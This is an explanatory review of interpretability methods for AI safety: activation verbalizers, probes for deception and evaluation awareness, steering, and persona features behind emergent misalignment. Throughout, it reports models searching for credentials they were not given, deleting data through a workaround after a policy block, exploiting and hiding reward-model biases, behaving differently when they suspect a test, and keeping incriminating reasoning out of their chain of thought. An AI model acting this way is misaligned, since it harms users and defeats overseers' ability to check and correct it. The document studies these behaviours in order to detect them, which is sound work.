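Some features that are active during rule-breaking also influence it, but strengthening them doesn't always increase it. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Anthropic resampled the model's behaviour while weakening or strengthening this feature, and both changes reduced the searching. Weakening it led the model to approach the task by ordinary means without considering the search, while strengthening it often led the model to stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad behaviour more common, and only greater strengthening led to refusal.

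Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness, so a low level brings the action to mind while a high level triggers the model's tendency to refuse. The supporting evidence is that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all represent negative, agitated states such as disgust and rage. But the similarity is slight, with a cosine of only 0.13 for the top three, where 1 means the same direction. If Anthropic is right, a high level of this feature doesn't show on its own whether the model is about to break a rule or refuse.

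The researchers also looked for directions that affect destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user never asked the model to delete. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made such actions more common, because the model deliberated less beforehand, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. Without steering, positive emotions were also more active just before a destructive action than before a comparable harmless step. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected, and few people would have listed calm in advance as a warning sign of destructive behaviour.

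### Natural language autoencoders

A method that describes activations in words does not need such a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains its verbalizer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of the verbalizer and a second model, the reconstructor, which turns the verbalizer's text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to read. Each round of training has four steps:

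1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one layer for one token, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with $h$ inserted where one of the tokens would normally go. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where $h$ was recorded, reads $z$ and outputs its estimate $\hat{h}$. It never receives the original text or activation.
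4. The squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

Together, the two models minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

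where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and FVE is the fraction of variance explained. For example, if guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The trained NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

The copies cannot do this at first. A model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input in place of a word, so an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 many text fragments and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4 before reinforcement learning began.

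Explanations can also help researchers trace a fault to its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one transcript, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the one plausible cue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the user's real first language being Russian. The researchers then suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

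### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false explanation

Reconstruction error is a proxy for the quality of an explanation, but it doesn't directly measure whether the explanation is true or readable. The verbalizer could lower the error by writing in a code that only the reconstructor can decode. This happened in some early runs without the warm start, where the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To check for a subtler code in the final NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

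The verbalizer could also copy the target model's input text, and the reconstructor could then recompute the activation from it. Explanations sometimes quote this text, but they are too short to reproduce all of it because the researchers trained on activations from passages longer than the explanations.

A false statement can also help the reconstructor. The NLA's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records falsely said that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. The claim is still about Korean history, so it moves the reconstruction in roughly the right direction. When the researchers deleted individual claims from explanations, removing true claims raised the error most, but removing false claims on the right subject raised it more than removing unrelated ones. These were averages over noisy results, so reconstruction error is a poor test of whether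 any single claim is true.

False claims were common in the explanations, and their rate stayed roughly flat through training even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general subject were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore looked for repeated themes when reading explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a rhyming couplet. Readers can check that claim against the prompt, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects in the same way, and the error rates for claims about the text may not apply to it.

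The warm start adds to this concern because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions for it by imagining what a model would be thinking, without seeing any activations, and the verbalizer learned to write the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do.

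Editing an explanation can change the model's behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions indicating that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations, then steered the model with the difference between the reconstructor's outputs for the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. In this case, then, the explanation had captured something that influences the model's choice. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

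### Measuring evaluation awareness

A safety test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model recognises the test and behaves better as a result. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 before its release in July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reproduces the findings. In one evaluation, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. Yet when testers asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time. The second figure measures what the model can work out when asked, which may be more than it considers while doing a task.

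Asking a model directly about testing may also make it suspect a test. For this reason, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (July 2025) uses linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a similar reason for using the NLA, and add that a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

Anthropic measured how often Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested by choosing 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and having a language model grade the NLA's explanation of each. A transcript counted as aware if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned its suspicions. The figure was below 1% in conversations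 from real users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

These percentages depend on the counting rule. If the 50 readings were independent, flags on as few as 0.6% of tokens would mark 26% of transcripts as aware. Reading 200 tokens instead of 50 would give a higher figure for the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and advise using the results only to compare conditions. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model expressed it.

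Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the measure moved when the belief should have changed:

- They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. It flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.
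- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. In all six evaluations where they tried both, the measure rose and fell accordingly.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the explanations are invented. But all of these results would also occur if the NLA's explanations only reflected how much a transcript resembles a test. Rewording a transcript to be more realistic removes the resemblance, and the steering direction came from a prompt that mentioned testing. On SWE-bench Verified, some explanations described a task only as consistent with the benchmark's format. A model could recognise the format without concluding that its actions had no real consequences, and only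 that conclusion would clearly undermine a safety test.

Anthropic measured Mythos Preview differently, using the verbalizer to read the token just before each of the model's turns in simulated conversations. After removing scenarios that mentioned evaluation, it found some form of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In internal coding sessions the rate was about 0.3%. Anthropic also used a difference-of-means probe, built from prompts with and without a statement that they were a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of the two must be a poor measure of awareness in many transcripts. Anthropic had more confidence in cases that both flagged.

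How much evaluation awareness matters depends on how the model behaves without it. When Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from internal directions that represent testing and monitoring, the model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a review of that card, which Anthropic had Mythos Preview write. According to the review, suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.7, the next model, increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models.

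Counting only the times models say they are being tested may become less useful. The blogger thezvi predicts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that later Opus models will get better at recognising evaluations but say so less often, partly for strategic reasons and partly because it will be too obvious to mention.

### The auditing game

For a test with a known answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model organism from earlier work, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score responses during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the organism to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the organism and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered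 that the organism was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models.

Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12–15% of the time. Anthropic reports that auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The researchers trained both the NLA and an SAE only on generic text. The SAE had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connected them, and it did not reliably help.

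The auditors still failed more than 85% of the time on a model whose fault researchers had planted. The result also depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA two thirds of the way through, the depth used for the SAE in the Mythos Preview audit, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

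Searching the data sometimes worked better than reading activations. Auditors who could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, often found it almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no advantage. The NLA is most useful when the data is missing or too large to search, or when no particular document caused the problem.

### Later system cards

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so using one to read every token of even a single transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. SAE features and probes take little enough compute to monitor a whole training run.

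For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran an NLA mostly on transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged. A Claude-based investigator looked for places where the internal evidence contradicted the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The main groups were thoughts about a grader, awareness that an action was destructive or out of scope, awareness of attempted manipulation, awareness of inventing facts, treating notes to later sessions as self-preservation, and representing the user as having consented when they had not. Anthropic describes these as recurring themes but does not report how often they occurred. The approach would miss a model with bad intentions if its behaviour did not trigger the monitors.

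In one example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the NLA's text included "maybe the grader is lenient", though the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The model's final answer gave the double-counted total but left out the note. The omission is consistent with the NLA's text, but carelessness could also explain it.

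Another example is harder to interpret. After a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database, it used a workaround without asking permission. Just before it did so, the NLA's explanations indicated that the user had already approved, but the transcript contains no approval. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model believed it had approval. But NLAs are known to invent details, so the verbalizer may have invented the approval. Steering with an edited explanation, as in the odd-number experiment, could help distinguish these possibilities.

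Anthropic had used the same kind of investigator on Claude Mythos 5, and says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware when its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, which concerns an earlier model, argues that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This objection applies to the whole approach, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under investigation, another Claude model reads its output, and Claude groups the findings. A misconception shared by Claude models could pass through every stage before a person sees the result.

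OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures verbalized metagaming, a similar kind of reasoning about grades and rewards. The measure relies on the model's chain of thought, so it cannot detect reasoning the model doesn't write down. This limitation may matter more for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can avoid incriminating itself in its chain of thought.

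## Testing what a high-scoring feature tracks

A high score shows only that a probe or SAE feature did well on the test used to select it. New data that separates the target property from its usual cues can show what the feature tracks, and intervening on the feature can help show whether the model uses it.

### Four hypotheses about deception probes

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a study from May 2026, investigates why deception probes fail on unfamiliar data. For its main dataset, four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when prompted to be honest and once when prompted to answer falsely. Logistic regression probes on the last token of the response reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 for all four models.

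The study fixed its predictions for four hypotheses before collecting any data:

- **Single direction.** One direction represents deception of every kind, so a probe trained on one kind should score at least 0.90 on the others.
- **Subspace.** Different kinds of deception use different directions, all within a small set of dimensions.
- **Cone.** Deception also occupies several directions, but they have a sign. If moving one way means deception, moving the opposite way does not.
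- **Entropy.** The probes really measure how uncertain the model is about its next word, which might rise when it lies.

Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. If the model gives the possible next words probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one word is certain and highest when all words are equally likely. If the probes measured entropy, their scores should have correlated with it above 0.8. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the strongest correlation was 0.454, and the correlations varied in sign. Removing everything in the activations that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The study rejects the entropy hypothesis on strong evidence.

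The study also rejects the idea that a single direction represents deception, partly for a poor reason. It compressed the activations to their leading principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and fitted probes to those. Probes on one component scored an AUROC of 0.61–0.80, and probes on five scored 0.91–0.99. But the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that best separates deceptive from honest responses. The probe fitted to the full activations also projects them onto a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998.

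Testing probes on datasets they were not trained on gives better evidence. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on examples where the model's answer contradicts its belief. The second score is well below 0.5, so the probe largely inverted the ranking. Retraining the probes at whichever layer suited the new dataset did not help on average. None of these probes captures deception in general, though a direction fitted to all three datasets at once might do better.

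The study could not settle whether deception occupies a subspace or a cone. It looked for directions in which the differences between paired deceptive and honest activations varied more than copies of those differences with randomly flipped signs, and found none. This result was almost guaranteed, because flipping a vector's sign leaves its square unchanged, so the copies should vary about as much as the originals, or more, in every direction.

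### Changing the style of the answers

The study then added a style to the prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", and applied the original probes without retraining them. A response in any style can be honest or deceptive, so a good detector should ignore the style. From the smallest model to the largest, the mean AUROC over eight styles was 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, the last of which is no better than guessing. The proposed explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and so overwrite the cues that the probes had learned. In *Did you lie?*, however, detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted.

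To fix the probes, the study added training examples in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested on the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). The table gives the mean AUROC on the four unseen styles.

| Model | Original probe, first experiment | Original probe, repair experiment | Probe trained on four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
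| 27 billion parameters | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the probe's apparent recovery on the largest model, from useless to nearly perfect, came from a change of layer. The repair experiment read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 the original probe already scored 0.921 on these styles. Training on varied styles added about 0.06. It helped especially with sarcasm, where the AUROC on the largest model rose from 0.793 to 0.932. The smaller model's original probe also did much better in the repair experiment, and the study gives no reason for this. The claim that larger models make probes more fragile is much less secure than the finding that varied training helps, because the fragility may depend on which layer the probe reads.

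### Told to deceive, but answering correctly

Models don't always lie when a prompt tells them to. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, depending on the model, the response contained the correct answer. A probe that detects false answers should do worse on these examples, but the probe scored about the same on them. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.998 where the model had given a false answer and 0.999 where it had not. On the largest model, the scores were 1.000 and 0.998.

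The sorting was crude because it only checked whether the expected answer appeared word for word. For example, it counted "World War II" as a successful lie about when the musical *South Pacific* is set, because the expected answer was "WWII". Still, such errors are unlikely to explain why the scores are almost identical.

The probes therefore detect that the model has been told to deceive, whether or not it goes on to do so. They might be detecting an intention that the instruction produced, which would be useful for monitoring, or just the instruction. Two other results make it plausible that they detect just the instruction. The AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers, where a trace of the prompt is more likely to appear than a plan. And a classifier using word frequencies in the responses scored only about 0.48–0.56, so the probes were using information that was barely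 present in those frequencies.

Training on several styles cannot separate these explanations either. Every styled example still came with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, so the probes may only have learned to recognise that instruction more reliably. Separating intention from instruction would require examples of the model deceiving without being told to.

### Aletheia's Quest

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (July 2026) was a contest to build the best lie detector. Nine independent teams supplied the data. The contest used the same definition of a lie as Liars' Bench. In one track, detectors could use the conversation, the suspect model's answers to further questions, and a small trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

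EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, led both tracks for most of the month and published an account of what it learned. Teams could check their detectors on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, each with lies from three model families. Averaging over the families gives these AUROCs:

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge reading the text | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
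| Baseline probe, mean activation | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Baseline probe, follow-up question | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Baseline probe, "Did you lie?" | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The baseline judge beat the three probes overall only because of Iris, which it had almost solved before the contest began. On Notus, the judge and all three probes scored close to chance. The baseline results therefore don't show that reading text is generally better than probing.

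EleutherAI's improvement on Notus came mostly from using the judge more carefully. The judge first answered the user's question with the suspect's reply hidden, then rewrote the reply as a plain list of claims. It then classified the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the order of the two options swapped the second time to cancel out any bias from their order.

The entry with access to internals used the same procedure but added the suspect model's own verdict on the transcript. EleutherAI read this verdict from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and gave it the same weight as the judge's. The entry also included a linear probe, but used it only when the transcript contained tool calls and the judge found no claim it could check. Its score of 0.945 comes mainly from reading text, and much of the small gain over 0.926 may come from asking the model about itself rather than from the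 probe.

EleutherAI had trained more than ten linear probes, most of them by difference of means, and many did well on the development data but failed on the leaderboard. After the contest, it ran five of them on a wider collection, which it had expanded to 28 datasets and 6,168 examples. Each probe did very well on some datasets but gave significantly inverted scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset. If the significance threshold was the usual 5%, a useless probe would have about an even chance of a significant inversion on at least one of the 28, but it is unlikely that all five would have one by luck. The score of 0.147 in the Gemma 3 study also shows that large inversions occur.

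An inverted probe is worse than a weak one because it directs attention to the honest responses. EleutherAI interprets the inversion to mean that each probe picks up a real signal whose relation to lying changes with the context. That would fit what Natarajan and colleagues saw when the standard probe flagged a company representative's awkward but true statement.

### When the judge uses its own knowledge

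The judge's score is a proxy too. Many lies in the development data were false statements about the world, such as the claim that Somalia is "a delicious type of pasta". A judge can catch these by checking facts, without learning anything about what the suspect believes.

In an experiment on Gemma 3 27B, EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. It attached the same reply to every question, in which the model apologised and said it did not know the answer. The reply was false for the questions the model could answer and true for the others, but nothing in its wording distinguished the two cases.

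Three judges nevertheless reached AUROCs of 0.66–0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly was a better predictor of the label, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so a judge that can answer a question can predict that the suspect can too. Among the questions a judge could answer correctly, and among those it could not, EleutherAI found that the judge's performance at telling true denials from false ones was indistinguishable from chance.

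A judge of this kind would fail when the suspect knows something the judge does not, which is when a safety monitor is needed most. It would also struggle with a misleading report that contains no clearly false claim.

Some of the gains in contest scores will reflect fitting to Iris and Notus, because teams could submit every 30 minutes for most of the month and EleutherAI's two researchers evaluated around 290 detectors in that time. Another team, SAIN, overtook them on the last day with scores of about 0.97 and 0.95. EleutherAI published its account before the organisers had announced the final placements, which depended on private test data.

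### Steering and ablation

Tests on new data leave the model alone. Steering and ablation change its activations partway through the computation. If $d$ is a direction of length 1, then

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha d \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Steering adds $\alpha$ to the projection, and ablation sets the projection to zero. For example, the activation (3, −1, 2) has a projection of 3.4 onto the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Steering with $\alpha = 5$ adds (3, 0, 4) and produces (6, −1, 6), whose projection is 8.4. Ablation subtracts (2.04, 0, 2.72) and produces (0.96, −1, −0.72), whose projection is 0. A projection of zero may be unusual for the model, so some researchers set the projection to its average instead.

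Steering tests whether more of a feature is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If ablation changes nothing, the model might still use the property, because it could also hold the same information along other directions. Testing several steering strengths also helps. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, strengthening a feature for risky code often made the model refuse, so testing only one strength would have been misleading.

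These experiments need controls, because a large enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model. The usual control repeats the experiment with random directions of the same length, but this is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly everything the model represents, so it may do little at a strength where any meaningful direction would do a lot. Random features from the same SAE are a stricter comparison. Researchers also have to check that the steered answers still make sense, since a grader may mistake gibberish for a change of character.

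The matching control for ablation is to remove the same number of random directions as were removed for the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used it in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), a study of the language model BERT. They fitted a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier could predict the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property worsened word prediction. Removing many directions can also remove other properties that overlap with the intended one, and random directions do not fully control for this.

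### How a direction can work without being what the model uses

Even an intervention with the right controls can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen with patching. Researchers run a model on two inputs and replace the activations' projection onto a direction in one run with the projection from the other. If the output changes to match the other run's, the direction seems to carry the information.

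A network small enough to work through by hand shows the problem. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and computes its output from two of them:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first follows the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Patching along the direction that combines the first two, (1, 1, 0), from a run with $x = 3$ into a run with $x = 1$ adds (1, 1, 0) to the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1) and gives (2, 1, 1). The second number now contributes 2 to the output and the third contributes 1, so the output is 3, the same as if the patch had copied the third number.

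The direction works because its first part detects the input and its second part changes a channel that the network never uses. Ablation gives the same false impression, because removing this direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), with an output of 0, and removing the third number, which the network does use, also gives an output of 0.

Dropping the part of the direction that cannot affect the output removes the illusion. The remaining direction is (0, 1, 0), and the activation along it is zero in both runs, so patching along it changes nothing. In a real model it is harder to know which parts cannot affect the output, because many later components read the same activations.

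Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes some sensible explanations. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network is enough to establish the narrower point that a successful intervention does not identify the model's usual mechanism.

Steering raises the same worry more directly. Adding multiples of (0, 1, 0) to this network's activations can push its output to any value, although the activations never vary in that direction without intervention. The evidence that a model uses a feature is strongest when the feature changes with the behaviour without intervention, increasing it produces the behaviour, and removing it stops the behaviour.

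### OpenAI's persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) presents most of this evidence for one kind of misbehaviour, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang's team at OpenAI produced it with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to get money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

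The team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o before any chat training. It then narrowed the features down in five steps:

1. The researchers ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen. They averaged the rise over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest.
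2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that then had the strongest effect.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction and checked whether the misalignment fell.
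5. They read the passages on which each of the ten features was most active.

Wang and colleagues described the features only after selecting them, so a misleading label could not affect their choice. The strongest feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It distinguished jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestrained character from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the voice of a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

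All ten features increased misalignment when the researchers added them to the original model and reduced it when they subtracted them from the misaligned models. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona also made the incorrect advice in the training data easier to predict and almost all of the correct advice harder to predict. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the training loss by strengthening a character the model already represents, which brings other bad behaviour with it.

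This doesn't show that the toxic persona is the whole mechanism. Steering with it led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas the misaligned models made both. None of the ten features alone reproduced any misaligned model's pattern of behaviour. Subtracting a feature is also a weaker test than ablating it, because pushing a model strongly away from the toxic persona might improve its behaviour even if something else caused the misalignment. Wang and colleagues cite parallel work by Soligo and colleagues, who ablated the direction given by the mean difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. This improved the behaviour of many different misaligned models.

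The toxic persona feature distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. It also gave an early warning, with its activation rising when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, the model showed a different kind of misalignment. It sometimes gave misaligned and slightly incoherent answers, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. The team had also started the search from a known behaviour and prompts that reveal it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the four strongest of the ten features were still in the top 100, but two fell outside the top 1,000.

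### A follow-up with random features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models and added a control. They chose 126 features whose activation had changed during misalignment training and whose descriptions, such as manipulation or sarcasm, suggested a connection to misalignment. Of these, 25 each caused misalignment when the researchers steered with them. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the worst fine-tuned version of that model.

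As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the 200 that had risen most during fine-tuning. At each feature's best strength, the random features gave an average misalignment rate of 0.06–0.20%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones. So steering with just any feature from that pool is not enough to cause misalignment. The size of a feature's rise did not correlate with how well the feature worked for steering, so ranking features by that rise alone would have meant optimising a poor proxy.

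A feature that can cause a behaviour does not necessarily explain why a model shows it. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1%. But subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reduce it in the fine-tuned models. Those features may cause misbehaviour through a different mechanism from the one in the fine-tuned models.

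Reducing misalignment by changing a feature doesn't prove that the feature helped cause it either. In one version of Gemma 2, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. Fine-tuning had suppressed this feature, so its loss may have contributed to the misalignment, but making the model more polite might also mask misalignment that has another cause.

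Vetter and colleagues note that steering at other layers had much weaker effects, and that they could not search every layer. They measured misalignment by having a language model judge answers to eight questions, so the rates depend on what that model classifies as misaligned.

### Tests and their limits

The table lists this section's tests and the harmless lookalikes that Gupta and colleagues used. Each entry describes the case where the feature passed.

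| Test | What passing rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions, new styles of answer | The feature depends on the style of the training examples | It may detect the instruction to deceive |
| Told to deceive, but answered correctly (the score should fall) | The feature detects only the instruction | It may detect false answers, including honest mistakes |
| Harmless lookalikes, such as sarcasm and rehearsed lines | The feature responds to those surface signs | It may miss real deception |
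| Kinds of deception absent from training | The signal is limited to the kinds in the training data | It may fail or invert on kinds that nobody tested |
| Comparison with a judge that reads the text | That judge could have done as well without internals | A stronger judge might catch up |
| Steering, with random features as a control | Any push of that size would have the same effect | The model may not normally use the feature |
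| Ablation, with random directions as a control | Any removal of that size would have the same effect | The direction may combine an idle signal with an unused channel, or overlap with another property |
| Patching after dropping the parts that cannot affect the output | The effect depends on an idle signal, as in the small network | The model may work differently on other inputs |

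## When a search optimises its own score

Researchers rarely test only one feature. They, or software agents working for them, try many features, explanations or detectors, score each one, and keep the best. The winner's score usually overstates how good it is. One can write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$s_i = q_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $q_i$ is how well the candidate serves its purpose, $b_i$ is any credit the scorer gives for something else, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. A search that picks the largest $s_i$ favours candidates with a large $q_i$, but also those with a large $b_i$ or $\varepsilon_i$.

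Luck inflates the best score more as the number of candidates grows. If all the candidates are equally good and luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score will be too high by about $1.2\sigma$ with 5 candidates, $2.5\sigma$ with 100 and $3.2\sigma$ with 1,000. Suppose we test 150 detectors on 200 questions each, and each detector has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard deviation of their scores is then 3.5 percentage points, so the best detector should score about 59%. On new questions it would drop back to about 50%, just as the useless SAE feature with an AUROC of 0.73 would drop to 0.5.

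Retesting doesn't remove $b_i$, because the scorer gives the same undeserved credit again. If a judge gives longer explanations higher ratings, a search for the highest-rated explanation will tend to produce long ones, and the judge will still rate them highly on new data. Researchers need a different measure to notice the problem.

An agent that figures out how the scorer works can also raise $b_i$ on purpose, for example by recovering the answers to the test. The score alone doesn't distinguish a deliberate increase from an accidental one. When AlphaEvolve's prompts crashed the server, they would have counted as successes whether or not the system had aimed for a crash.

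### Refined explanations and their chance baseline

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, whose FeatureFinder searches for features, also built a system that improves feature descriptions. It starts with a description that a language model wrote in one attempt from the text that activated the feature most. The system then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar prompts that should not, and runs them all through the model. It scores the description on seven measures and proposes a revision based on the weakest scores. After up to four rounds, it ranks all the descriptions on each measure and picks the one with the best average rank.

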